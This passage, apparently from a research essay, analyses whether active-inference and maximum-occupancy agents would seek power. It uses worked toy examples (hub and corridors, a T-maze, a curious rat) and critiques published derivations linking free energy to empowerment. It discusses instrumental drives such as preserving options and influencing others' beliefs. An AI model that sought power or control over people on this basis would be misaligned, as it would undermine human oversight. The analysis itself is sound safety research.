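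The steady-state assumption is also strong. The appendix sets the negative log probability of each policy exactly equal to its score, with no normalizing constant, which is possible only if $F$ is zero. A robot that likes five rooms equally but has doors to only four cannot satisfy this condition, however it chooses. *Sophisticated Inference* focuses on systems that reach a steady state, so its result doesn't cover agents that are far from the states they prefer.

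### What the free energy rewards

Risk contains a mutual information of its own. Write $Q(s)$ for the distribution of final states averaged over the agent's policies. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(s)$ inside the logarithm splits the average risk in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{Q(s\mid\pi)}{P(s)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{Q(s\mid\pi)}{Q(s)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}\right] = I(\Pi;S) + D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)].$$

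Put this into the appendix's formula and the mutual information cancels:

$$F_\beta = I(\Pi;S) + D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)] - I(\Pi;S) = D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)].$$

Only the mismatch between final states and preferences is left, and at steady state that is zero too. Risk then becomes the mutual information between policies and states, according to a figure caption in the same appendix, so subtracting empowerment from risk subtracts a quantity from itself. The formula still calls for maximizing empowerment only if we assume that risk is held equal.

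An earlier lemma in the appendix appears to contradict the empowerment corollary, but the two are compatible because the mutual information between policies and outcomes enters the free energy twice, with opposite signs. The lemma derives generalized free energy as an upper bound on the mismatch between predicted and preferred outcomes, and states that policies and outcomes become independent when this bound is minimized. The agent's choice of policy then has no influence on the outcome, and the mutual information is zero.

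The same difference in sign appears in work outside this group of papers. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also connects free energy to empowerment, for a general theory of reinforcement learning. The connection requires turning free energy's regularization term "upside down", so that the agent maximizes what it would otherwise minimize.

Without the substitution, and with $\beta$ at its ordinary value of 1, the generalized free energy is

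$$F = D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)] + H(O\mid S) - H(\Pi\mid S).$$

An agent lowers $F$ by ending up where it prefers to be, by going where observations are clear, and by having many routes to the same end, which corresponds to a high $H(\Pi\mid S)$. Empowerment over states is the largest possible value of $H(\Pi)-H(\Pi\mid S)$, so it subtracts $H(\Pi\mid S)$, whereas raising $H(\Pi\mid S)$ lowers $F$. *Sophisticated Inference* also describes $H(\Pi\mid S)$ in terms of routes. In the systems it discusses, knowing where someone is now does not reveal how they got there, because many paths were open to them.

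The terms can also be grouped in a way that shows what kind of variety counts:

$$F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}[-\ln P(s)]}_{\text{expected cost}} + \underbrace{H(O\mid S)}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{H(\Pi,S)}_{\text{joint entropy}}.$$

The joint entropy measures how varied the policies and final states are, taken together. It increases as the agent's actions or their results become more varied, whether or not the actions control the results.

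### A hub and a corridor

Suppose an agent likes five end states equally, so its preference prior gives each of them 1/5, and it can always see which one it has reached. It has one action to take, and it might be in any of four places:

- a hub, where four actions lead to four different ends
- a corridor, where four actions lead to the same end
- a narrow corridor, with one action and one end
- a lottery room, where each of four actions leads at random to one of four ends.

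In the table, the mismatch is $D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)]$, and all scores except empowerment are in nats.

| Place | Mismatch with preferences | Spare routes, $H(\Pi\mid S)$ | $F$ | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 | 2 bits |
| Corridor | 1.609 | 1.386 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Narrow corridor | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 | 0 |
| Lottery room | 0.223 | 1.386 | −1.163 | 0 |

Every policy in the hub and the corridor scores $\ln 5$, or 1.609, and in both places the agent chooses evenly among four actions, so both have an $F$ of $\ln 5-\ln 4$, or 0.223. But empowerment is 2 bits in the hub and zero in the corridor. The narrow corridor has a much worse $F$ than the wide one, although its occupant has no less influence over where it ends up. The lottery room has the best $F$ of all, and there actions and results both vary but are independent of each other.

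The mismatch column also gives the free energy as the appendix rewrites it. Taken at face value, that version ranks the hub above both corridors, as empowerment would. Every policy carries the same risk in these three places, so they fit the special case that the appendix describes. The lottery room has less risk per policy, and there the rewritten free energy no longer agrees with empowerment. It ranks the room level with the hub, even though the agent has no influence there.

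Ordinary free energy doesn't reduce to empowerment even when all policies are equally risky and observations are clear. If the hub had a fifth door that led to the same place as one of the first four, all five policies would be equally risky, so the agent would take each door with probability 1/5 and reach the duplicated destination twice as often as any other. The mutual information between its choice and its destination would then be 1.92 bits. The extra door increases policy entropy, but empowerment, which is the maximum of this mutual information, is still 2 bits because there are still only four destinations. The agent would reach that maximum by treating the two doors to the same place as one.

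Even where the two formulas agree, the agents use them differently. An empowerment maximizer uses empowerment to compare places, while the agent in the appendix uses free energy to score the distribution it is about to choose from. Minimizing free energy at the hub makes the agent pick one of the four exits at random, which may take it somewhere with no exits.

A strong preference widens the gap. Suppose the preference prior gives 0.96 to one end and 0.01 to each of the others, and the corridor leads to the preferred end. Each of the corridor's four actions then scores $-\ln 0.96$, or 0.041, and its $F$ is $0.041-\ln 4$, or −1.345. The hub can also reach the preferred end, but its $F$ is higher, at 0.010, because its other three exits have such low preference probabilities that they add almost nothing. The agent therefore prefers the corridor, where all four actions lead to its goal, much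 as the robot preferred the dock that clamped its wheels. If the corridor had a single action, its $F$ would be 0.041 and the hub would be slightly better.

Policy entropy also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of policies, so with four actions it is at most 1.39 nats. The agent weighs this bonus less at higher precision, and at a precision of 4 the bonus is worth at most 0.35 nats. By comparison, a preference of 0.96 and one of 0.01 differ by 4.56 nats. An agent with preferences this strong would not give up its goal to gain policy entropy from a few extra actions.

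### The maximum occupancy principle

A third proposal rewards this kind of variety deliberately. In the *maximum occupancy principle*, or MOP, an agent has no goal except to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as the discounted sum of two entropies at every later step:

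$$V(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t\Big(w_A H(A\mid s_t) + w_S H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\right].$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ is the next state. The weight $w_A$ is positive, $w_S$ is zero or more, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that path entropy is the only measure that meets three conditions: rarer paths bring a larger gain, the gain varies smoothly with probability, and gains add up along a path.

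With $w_A=1$ and $w_S=0$, the value under the best choice probabilities satisfies

$$V(s) = \ln\sum_a \exp\Big(\delta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big).$$

The sum runs over the actions available in the state, so every extra action raises the state's value. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a room where the agent always has four actions has a value of $\ln 4/(1-0.9)$, or 13.9. A state where it can only stay put forever has a value of 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as such a state, so an MOP agent tries to stay alive, and will go and find food to do so, without any preference for food or survival. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* reports this pattern in a simulation where the MOP agent varied its actions widely until its energy ran low.

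An MOP agent values having future options for their own sake, even if they all lead to the same result. The room with value 13.9 would keep that value if all four of its actions had the same effect. With a positive $w_S$, the agent also values results it cannot predict. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this with a room where the agent moved at random regardless of its actions, and found that agents were more attracted to the room as $w_S$ increased. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there because they could not reliably find food.

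Kiefer objects that MOP agents avoid death only because the model gives dead agents no actions and no entropy. In a physically realistic model, a body that falls apart has *more* entropy, so death should attract an MOP agent with no built-in boundary between itself and its surroundings. Whether an agent avoids death also depends on how the modeller lists actions. If a dead agent kept nine actions that did nothing, then with $w_S$ at zero they would still count as nine options at every step, and an MOP agent would have no reason to avoid death.

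### Whether later options earn credit

An agent that seeks options must value them before it has them, so it must prefer the door to the hub while it is still outside. Policy entropy can produce this preference only if the agent counts the entropy of its later choices when it scores its first one.

*Sophisticated Inference* plans recursively, so its equations answer this directly. With $u$ for a single action, they have the form

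$$G(u_t) = \text{risk} + \text{ambiguity} + \mathbb{E}_{Q(o_{t+1}\mid u_t)}\Big[\sum_{u_{t+1}}Q(u_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})\,G(u_{t+1})\Big].$$

The agent imagines each observation that might follow its action, works out how likely it would be to take each next action, and averages the scores of those actions. It does not subtract entropy from the average. MOP's equation does include this entropy, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials equals an average plus an entropy. Maximum causal entropy control adds the same kind of entropy bonus to an ordinary reward. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) traces that framework to work by Ziebart in 2010.

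To see the difference, suppose the agent is outside and must choose which place to enter before it takes its final action. The table gives the score that each place contributes to the first choice, at a precision of 1. Lower scores are better.

| Place entered | Flat preference, average $G$ | Flat preference, with entropy bonus | Preference of 0.96, average $G$ | Preference of 0.96, with entropy bonus |
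|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.010 |
| Corridor | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.041 | −1.345 |
| Narrow corridor | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

With a flat preference, the recursive agent is indifferent between all three places and gives the hub no extra credit for its four distinct futures. With a strong preference, it rates the hub slightly below the narrow corridor, because it expects to leave the hub by a wrong exit about 3% of the time. It would choose the narrow corridor over the hub 53% of the time. An agent that expected always to take its best action would again be indifferent. Only the entropy bonus gives the hub an advantage over the narrow corridor, and even with that bonus, the corridor with four redundant actions does at least as well as the hub.

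Schemes that sum the weights of whole sequences differ on this point, because the logarithm of the sum includes the entropy of the later choices. With a flat preference, an agent using such a scheme would enter the hub four times as often as the narrow corridor. It would also enter the wide corridor four times as often as the narrow one, because the sum counts every sequence, even when several end in the same place.

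Even this credit for extra actions disappears in many models. *Sophisticated Inference* notes that its models assume every action is allowed from every state. An agent in a dead end can still try to walk in all four directions, and a robot with clamped wheels can still send every motor command. Losing control in such a model never shortens the list of actions. It makes more of them have the same effect, which $F$ does not penalize.

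A prior over actions can have the same effect. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that many methods reward entropy only relative to a default distribution of actions. If the default is uniform, the bonus becomes $H(A\mid s)-\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of actions available. Subtracting $\ln n$ cancels the entropy added by extra actions, so the agent has no preference for states with more of them.

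Recent derivations of planning from variational inference include a prior of this kind. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Nuijten and colleagues, presented the central result as the "Expected Free Energy theorem". Its purpose is to show that an agent can plan with the same kind of inference it uses to perceive, without a special procedure for scoring policies. Nuijten and colleagues add extra priors to the agent's model and find that the free energy then splits into two parts:

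$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(\pi)}[G(\pi)] + \text{complexity}.$$

Complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about what it will do, depart from its model. Policy entropy enters this term as a divergence from the model's prior over policies. If the agent's predictions follow its model, its prior is uniform over the actions available in each place, and its preferences are flat, the hub's free energy rises from 0.223 to 1.609, the same as the narrow corridor's.

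Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, goes further and removes the bonus on purpose. Waldeck extends the method to agents that have yet to learn how their sensors and actions work. The objective includes a correction from earlier work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues and by Nuijten and colleagues. At every step it adds $H(A\mid s)$, the entropy of the action given the current state, which "cancels the reward that the VFE pays for action entropy". (VFE is variational free energy.)

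Nuijten and colleagues explain that an agent that plans by assuming it will succeed and inferring what it must have done can also end up assuming good luck. The correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prevents this by turning the calculation back into one of expected reward, given that the agent cannot influence chance.

Waldeck's objective still rewards the entropy of the next state given the action. Empowerment subtracts this entropy, so the corrected agent gets some credit for less predictable results but none for having more actions.

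None of these papers discusses power-seeking, and the designers made their choices for other reasons. The 2025 account by Friston and colleagues still describes longer-term planning as summing expected free energy over successive actions, and refers back to the 2021 scheme. A designer could build an active inference agent that values future options through policy entropy, but would have to count the entropy of later choices and avoid cancelling it with a prior or a correction.

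### Kiefer's "empowered" agents

Kiefer makes the most developed case that active inference agents behave like empowerment maximizers. Kiefer treats empowerment as a kind of free energy and finds two of its terms already present in active inference, a drive towards clear observations and a drive for control over states. Kiefer concludes that active inference agents are "empowered" in the sense that they maximize the entropy of future states while keeping those states controllable. They are further constrained to maximize the evidence for their own model of the world, including the outcomes it leads them to expect.

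The derivation begins with an error. In the preprint of February 2025, Kiefer correctly lists the standard ways of writing mutual information, which for policies and final observations include

$$I(\Pi;O) = H(\Pi)-H(\Pi\mid O) = H(O)-H(O\mid\Pi).$$

The derivation then uses $H(\Pi)-H(O\mid\Pi)$, which combines the first term of one identity with the second term of the other. The March 2025 version in the journal *Entropy* keeps this expression.

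The mixed expression equals the mutual information only when policies and observations have the same entropy. They do in the hub, where the expression correctly gives 2 bits. It also gives 2 bits in the corridor, where the agent has no influence. For a single action with four equally likely results, it gives −2 bits, but mutual information cannot be negative.

Two later steps have similar problems. Kiefer splits the uncertainty of observations under a policy into ambiguity and the uncertainty of states. The split is exact only if the agent can tell from the observation which state it is in. With two equally likely states and a lamp that shows green or red at random, the split gives 2 bits of uncertainty about the lamp's colour, when the correct value is 1 bit. Kiefer then mixes the same two identities again to combine the remaining entropies into a mutual information between policies and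 states.

A weaker form of the result holds. An agent's policy affects the state, and the state affects what the agent observes, so the agent's influence over observations cannot exceed either its influence over states or the information that observations carry about states. An empowerment maximizer therefore has reason to seek both controllable states and clear observations. Active inference agents share the second aim because their objective penalizes ambiguity.

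Empowerment involves control over states, but it doesn't follow that active inference rewards such control. The average risk contains the mutual information between policies and states with a *positive* sign, so an agent that minimizes risk has reason, other things being equal, to reduce that information. Kiefer also argues that agents without preferences choose states that are informative about observations, and so in effect maximize the information between actions and observations. The lottery room is a counterexample. Each of its actions brings an observation that tells the agent which of four states it has reached, but no action influences which state it reaches.

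Kiefer's comparison with MOP is more convincing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the best policy under expected free energy is deterministic unless policies tie, and conclude that such agents lack variety. Kiefer replies that a full variational treatment also maximizes policy entropy. Both are right, but about different objectives. An agent that minimizes only the average of $G$ picks the best policy, while one that minimizes $F$ spreads probability across policies.

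Kiefer suggests that the main difference between this broader form of active inference and MOP is the constraint of model evidence. This is exactly right for a single decision. The joint entropy in $F$ is $H(\Pi)+H(S\mid\Pi)$, which is MOP's reward for one step with both weights set to 1, and cost and ambiguity are the constraints. For longer plans, whether it holds depends on whether the agent counts the entropy of its later choices.

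Kiefer notes that MOP approximates empowerment if $w_S$ is negative, because the agent is then rewarded for varied actions with predictable results. With weights of 1 and −1, the reward for a step is $H(A)-H(S'\mid A)$, which is the mixed expression with states in place of observations. This reward approximates empowerment well where different actions have different results, but it fails in the corridor, where they don't.

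In the journal version, but not the preprint, Kiefer expects preferences to make active inference agents behave quite differently from empowerment maximizers, because committing to a goal means no longer keeping options open. At the hub, the agent with a preference of 0.96 could transmit 2 bits through its choice of exit, which is what Wilson and colleagues call its potential empowerment. When it chooses by softmax at a precision of 1, it takes the preferred exit 97% of the time, and its actual empowerment is 0.24 bits.

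## Information-seeking: when reducing uncertainty brings control

Preferences draw an active inference agent towards particular outcomes, and policy entropy adds at most a modest bonus for variety. Expected free energy also rewards information gain, which may be its closest link to power. An agent that learns what its actions will do can choose among their results, so curiosity can increase its control.

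### An arrow in a T-maze

Wilson and colleagues demonstrate this in a simplified T-maze, where an agent can go left, right or down to a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and an arrow at the cue points to it. Both arms are traps, so once the agent enters one, it sees the same thing (cheese or shock) whatever it does next. The agent makes two moves but plans only one ahead, so it cannot foresee that the arrow will help it reach the cheese.

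They calculate empowerment from the agent's beliefs at three points:

- At the start it is 1 bit. Left and right both promise an even chance of cheese or shock, so the three actions have only two distinguishable results.
- After the cue it is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The agent now knows which arm brings cheese, which brings a shock, and that staying brings another look at the arrow.
- In either arm it is 0.

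An agent that minimizes expected free energy goes to the cue because reading the arrow gives it 1 bit of information. This also increases its empowerment, although its objective doesn't include empowerment. Wilson and colleagues conclude that designers need not add empowerment as a separate goal, since minimizing free energy already produces accurate beliefs and actions that preserve the agent's ability to form such beliefs.

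Reading the arrow lets the agent use influence it already had. The maze does not change, so an onlooker who knew where the cheese was would calculate the agent's empowerment as 1.585 bits from the start.

It also gives up that influence one move later. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that loves cheese always visits the cue and then enters the trap. Such an agent has 0 bits throughout by their measure of actual empowerment, which takes preferences into account.

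An empowerment maximizer would also go to the cue first, but its second move would differ. In a ten-move game, it would stay at the cue, where its empowerment would be 1.585 bits, compared with 0 in either arm. It would know where the cheese was but would not eat it, because eating it would end the agent's influence. An observer therefore cannot tell from the first move alone which kind of agent is in the maze.

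The result also depends on how the agent models the arms. Wilson and colleagues give both arms a single hidden state that produces cheese or shock like a coin toss, so the agent expects to learn nothing from entering one. But an arm that holds cheese continues to hold it, so finding the cheese reveals the layout as surely as the arrow does. *Sophisticated Inference* describes a similar game and notes that all three choices are informative at first. If the agent treats the layout as the hidden state, entering an arm also gives it 1 bit of information.

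The table gives the score of each first move in nats (lower is better) for a preference prior of 0.6 for cheese, 0.1 for shock and 0.15 for each direction of the arrow. In the two-step columns, the agent takes its best action on the second move.

| First move | One step, arm as coin toss | One step, arm reveals layout | Two steps, arm reveals layout | Two steps, expected cost only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
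| Cue | 1.204 | 1.204 | 1.715 | 2.408 |
| Left or right arm | 1.407 | 0.714 | 2.120 | 2.813 |

With the coin-toss model, information gain leads a short-sighted agent to choose the cue, as Wilson and colleagues found. When an arm reveals the layout, the same agent goes straight into a trap. An agent that looks two steps ahead goes to the cue, and so does an ordinary planner that counts only expected cost, because following the arrow guarantees the cheese. Any agent that plans far enough ahead has reason to acquire information that serves its goal. The information term matters most when the agent cannot foresee a use for what it learns, and it can then lead the agent into a trap as easily as to the cue.

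Wilson and colleagues acknowledge another limit. In the standard T-maze from pymdp, a software package for active inference, the agent also observes its position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the first move. They designed a smaller maze to avoid this. They also suggest calculating both empowerment and information gain using only the observations that the agent has preferences about, which would make it curious about cheese and shocks but not about its position as such.

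### When information and control come apart

In the T-maze, the informative place is also the only one that isn't a trap, so the example cannot separate the value of knowing from the value of staying free. The general relationship is easier to state with a hidden fact $C$, such as the position of the cheese, that the agent's choice of action does not affect. Learning $C$ never lowers empowerment on average:

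$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\max_{p(a)} I(A;O\mid C=c)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{p(a)} I(A;O).$$

The left side is the agent's expected empowerment after it learns $C$, and the right side is its empowerment before. The inequality holds because knowing $C$ never makes it harder to work out from the observation which action the agent took.

An individual discovery can still lower an agent's empowerment, even when checking raises it on average. Suppose a robot has a switch wired to a lamp, and there is a 50% chance that someone has cut the wire. If the wire is intact, the lamp follows the switch, and if it is cut, the lamp stays dark. The robot's empowerment is 0.32 bits before it checks the wire. Checking raises this to 1 bit if the wire is intact and lowers it to 0 if the wire is cut, for an average of 0.5 bits.

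The inequality also assumes that the agent loses nothing else by learning. On the frozen lake, the agent without preferences learned where the frisbee was by stepping onto a square it could never leave, and so lost all its influence.

Learning also doesn't have to raise empowerment. For example, a fixed camera with disconnected motors faces a dial that may be at any of eight positions. Its first look gives it all 3 bits of information about the dial, but its empowerment is 0 both before and after. The camera gains information without any empowerment, which contradicts Wilson and colleagues' claim that an agent needs empowerment to gain information in the first place. Their claim does fit agents that must move to see, such as the one in the maze.

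An agent can also gain control without learning anything. Suppose a robot is locked in a room of a building it knows perfectly, next to a button that opens doors to four other rooms. Pressing the button raises its empowerment over where it goes next from 0 to 2 bits, or slightly more if staying put counts as an option. The robot learns nothing, because it already knew what the button did and what the rooms contained. An empowerment maximizer would press the button, but an active inference agent would do so only if it preferred something that the open doors made possible.

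Information gain leads to control when the agent is uncertain about the effects of its own actions. Learning about distant stars, or about a conversation it cannot join, gives it no influence over them.

### How long curiosity lasts

*Sophisticated Inference* simulates a rat driven almost entirely by curiosity. The rat lives on an eight-by-eight grid where any cell may give a mild shock, and at first it doesn't know which cells do. It dislikes shocks but has no preferred location. In 64 moves it visits nearly every cell, because each visit uses up a cell's novelty and makes the unvisited cells more attractive by comparison. Without the information term, the rat returns to its starting cell after one move and stays there, as described earlier.

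The rat learns by counting the shocks and safe visits in each cell. With these two possible outcomes, the simulation estimates a cell's novelty as $1/(2n)$ nats, where $n$ is the sum of the cell's two counts. Each count starts at 1/64, so an unvisited cell has an $n$ of 1/32 and a novelty of 16 nats. The novelty falls to 0.48 after one visit, 0.25 after two, and about 0.005 after a hundred.

The starting figure is far too high, because an observation with only two possible values cannot carry more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. With the exact information gain and the published preferences about shocks, an unvisited cell would score about 0.46 and a cell that had proved safe once would score about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so this rat would have reason to stay put too. The simulation shows how strong curiosity affects behavior, but the curiosity is this strong because the information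 gain was approximated.

Having a goal limits what the agent explores. In another run, the rat preferred to be near the centre and had five attempts of eight moves each. After four attempts, it had learned enough to plan the shortest safe path and had explored only the parts of the grid around it.

Curiosity fades in a fixed world because the agent can learn each fact only once. Its total expected information gain over its life cannot exceed the uncertainty it began with. If exactly one of 64 cells gives a shock, a rat can gain at most 6 bits by finding out which, however long it lives. *Sophisticated Inference* shows the same decline in a T-maze where the reward is always on the left after the first couple of trials. A rat that plans two moves ahead stops consulting the cue at trial 16 of 32, and one that plans a single move ahead stops at trial 10.

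A changing world keeps creating new uncertainty for the robot to resolve. Suppose a lamp switches between green and red with a probability of 10% at every step, and the robot sees its colour without error. If the robot last looked one step ago, looking again gives it 0.47 bits of information on average. After five steps, the gain is 0.92 bits, and it approaches 1 bit as the time since the last look grows. A robot with many such lamps would have a lasting reason to patrol them, and therefore to keep its wheels working, its battery charged and the doors open. This looks much like the instrumental behaviour that preferences can produce.

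The patrol gives the robot no reason to control the lamps, because if it fixed them all at green, it would have nothing left to learn from them. Curiosity also gives it no reason to stay mobile when it can learn without moving. A screen that shows a random colour at every step provides 1 bit of information per look forever if the robot's model treats the colour as a hidden state, but none if the model treats it as noise (the same modelling choice as in the T-maze). A robot with the first model and no other preferences could sit in front of the screen indefinitely, with no influence over what it sees.

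In practice, agents may also keep exploring after they have learned what they need. Schneider (2021) points out in the master's thesis *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation* that approximation errors make it unlikely that the estimated information gain ever reaches exactly zero. How much this affects behavior depends on the spread of the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers observations near a target, with a spread of $\sigma$, the penalty for missing the target is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. Doubling the spread cuts this penalty to a quarter and leaves the value of information unchanged. An agent with too narrow a spread hardly explores and may never find a good solution, while one with too wide a spread may go on exploring when it could already do the task well.

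### Is control just a way to make the future predictable?

A bolder argument is that power-seeking and free energy minimization are the same thing. What happens next depends partly on an agent's decisions and partly on things it does not control. The agent can predict its own decisions, so surprises come from everything else, such as the weather, a rival or a faulty motor. Bringing any of these under control removes a source of surprise. An agent would then gain power to exactly the extent that it lowered the free energy of its surroundings, and it would reach the limit of power when nothing outside it could surprise it.

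Control can make the future predictable, but an agent can also make it predictable without control. The argument fails because it assumes otherwise. Suppose a lamp shows green or red each minute, following a timetable that someone drew up at random. A robot that wants to know what it will see next could take over the switch, read the timetable or shut itself in a dark cupboard. Each of these reduces its uncertainty about the next observation from 1 bit to 0. Only taking over the switch gives it any influence over the lamp, and it would be just as certain if it then gave up that influence by welding the switch in one position.

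The cupboard is a version of the *dark room problem*, a standard objection to the free energy principle, the theory that living things persist by keeping their surprise low. As Schneider summarizes it, an agent that wants only to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there forever. Karl Friston answers that a dark room can surprise an agent that expects something else. An animal that expects not to be hungry will leave to look for food, and even a mouse at home in a dark burrow will come out when some other preference goes unmet.

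This answer appeals to animals' preferences to explain why most of them don't shut themselves away, so it doesn't support the claim that minimizing free energy leads to power in general. Information gain gives an agent a second reason to leave the room, at least until it knows what is outside. An agent that knows its surroundings, and whose preference prior is satisfied by a quiet room, has no reason to go anywhere. The rat without an information term withdrew in this way.

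The argument also assumes that power is worth having only if the future is uncertain. A chess player who sees a forced win, for example, has no use for spare moves. This assumption is true of *spare* options. Suppose an agent can choose one of two boxes, each with an independent 50% chance of holding a prize. If it can look inside both before choosing, its chance of getting a prize is 75%. If it must choose without looking, its chance is 50%, the same as with one box. The second box is useful only because the agent will learn something before it chooses.

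The premise fails for options and resources that the agent needs to carry out a plan. The robot that charged its battery before returning to the green lamp knew everything about its world and still had reason to charge first. A player with a forced win may likewise need to capture a particular piece on the way. Turner and colleagues' theorems on power-seeking also concern worlds that the agent observes fully.

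Prediction and control are more closely linked when the source of surprise is another person. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* describes social power as the capacity to shape what others attend to, what they believe and which futures they can imagine. Powerful people and institutions have better access to information and influence what others can model. They can use these advantages to reduce their own uncertainty while increasing that of others. They can also offer a simple story that many people adopt, which makes those people easier to predict.

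On this account, one possible sign of such power is that when two people talk until they agree, one changes their beliefs much less than the other. For example, one person starts out 90% sure of a story and the other 50% sure, and they settle on 88%. Measured by KL divergence, the first person's beliefs have moved by 0.002 nats and the second's by 0.33. The numbers would be the same if the first person were better informed, as a doctor usually is when talking to a patient, so they cannot establish power by themselves.

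*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* is a conceptual work and doesn't simulate any of this. It treats empowerment as the more direct measure of control and expected free energy as a guide to the role of information, and it leaves combining the two to later research. It also describes how reducing uncertainty can lead to power over others. An agent surrounded by people can make its world more predictable by influencing what they believe, but it can also do so by getting to know them or by avoiding them.

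### Where the information term comes from

Curiosity could be a general feature of agents that minimize free energy or a feature of one particular score, depending on where the information term comes from. When an agent updates its beliefs, it minimizes *variational free energy*, an upper bound on the surprise of the observations it has already made. Proponents of active inference have often argued that such an agent must also minimize the free energy of future observations. On their account, the agent doesn't know what these will be, so it minimizes their expected free energy, and curiosity follows without being added separately.

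Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this derivation. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) restates the case as two conditions on any free energy of the future. It should be a divergence between the agent's approximate posterior (its beliefs after seeing an observation) and its model of future states, and it should bound the log evidence of future observations, as variational free energy does for past ones. Expected free energy fails these conditions. A different quantity, the *free energy of the future* (FEF), meets them:

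$$\text{FEF}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln \tilde P(o,s)\big], \qquad G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln Q(s\mid \pi)-\ln \tilde P(o,s)\big].$$

Here $\tilde P(o,s)$ is the agent's model with its preferences built in. The formulas differ only in their first term, where FEF uses the agent's beliefs after it has seen the observation and $G$ uses its beliefs before. This difference is the information gain, so $G = \text{FEF} - \text{information gain}$. On this analysis, curiosity comes from the choice to define $G$ with the earlier beliefs.

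Millidge and colleagues propose replacing it with the *free energy of the expected future* (FEEF), the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. They present FEEF as a better-founded objective that keeps the drive to explore. Schneider shows that if the agent infers states from observations in the same way in both futures, this divergence reduces to risk over observations. The two docks from the earlier example, one with an accurate lamp and one with a random lamp, illustrate this, with scores in bits.

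| Policy | FEF | FEEF | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| North dock, accurate lamp | 1.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| South dock, random lamp | 1.74 | 0.74 | 1.74 |

Only $G$ favors the dock where the robot would learn something. Millidge and colleagues describe FEF as actively discouraging exploration, but in this example FEF neither rewards nor penalizes it, because with exact inference and preferences over observations, FEF equals the expected cost.

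Schneider also questions how the information gain enters $G$ when the agent has preferences over states. The usual derivation takes the probability of each state given an observation, assuming the agent's preferences come true, and replaces it with the probability under the policy being scored. For most common models, the two are exactly equal only if the policy doesn't affect the state.

Schneider illustrates the difference with a mouse that can stay put or move to a spot with a 50% chance of holding a trap. Moving would show the mouse whether the trap is there, but a trap would kill it 20% of the time. The mouse has one move and prefers only to stay alive, so the information is useless to it. Lower scores are better. Under the approximate score, moving gets 1.29 and staying 1.50, so the mouse moves with a probability of 55%. Under the exact score, moving gets 23.88 and staying 1.53, so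 the mouse practically always stays.

The example shows that the choice of formula can reverse an agent's behaviour, but it is an extreme case. The preferences that Schneider derives for the mouse give zero probability to being at the second spot, with or without a trap. The mouse therefore avoids the spot because its preferences treat being there as nearly impossible, and the enormous score is little evidence of how curious a less constrained agent would be. The criticism also doesn't apply to agents that define $G$ directly as risk over observations plus ambiguity, since the information gain then follows by algebra. Champion and colleagues raise a different objection to that definition, that nobody has rigorously justified it as the starting point.

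Friston and colleagues have replied with an argument from physics. As Champion and colleagues report, two papers from 2023 start from the paths that physical systems follow and identify a class of systems for which the different forms of expected free energy coincide. These systems have practically no random fluctuations, so an observation reveals the state almost perfectly. Ambiguity is then close to zero and adds nothing to the description. Friston and colleagues keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations and behave like systems of this class. Champion and colleagues answer that this leaves the general case open, since many agents have noisy sensors. The reply excludes places like the south dock, where the lamp is random.

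*Sophisticated Inference* gives an earlier justification, which also leaves room for choice. Its first derivation obtains the ambiguity term by assuming a prior over policies that favours states with clear observations. To explain why an agent should have this prior, it considers systems that settle into a steady state. But the steady-state argument allows any weight $\beta \geq 0$ on ambiguity, and an agent with $\beta = 0$ minimizes risk regardless of whether its observations are clear. The paper concentrates on systems that pass through many configurations on the way to their steady state, and associates these with large information gain. This focus doesn't show that every system that minimizes free energy is of this kind.

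The most recent reply is to accept that something must be added, and to add it to the agent's model. The Expected Free Energy theorem that Nuijten and colleagues proved in 2025 depends on extra priors, which they call "epistemic priors". In their 2026 version, they argue that planning this way is more consistent with the free energy principle. Waldeck summarizes the strategy as keeping the objective and changing the model, and gives separate priors for different things an agent might learn. One raises the probability of observations that would teach the agent about its sensors, and another raises the probability of transitions that would teach it how the world responds to its actions.

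Curiosity comes from these epistemic priors rather than from free energy minimization, since an agent with the same objective but no epistemic priors would not be curious. A designer can therefore decide how curious an agent is, and about what. Of Waldeck's two priors, the one for transitions is more likely to increase an agent's control, because it rewards the agent for learning what its actions do.

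## Whether the power-seeking theorems apply

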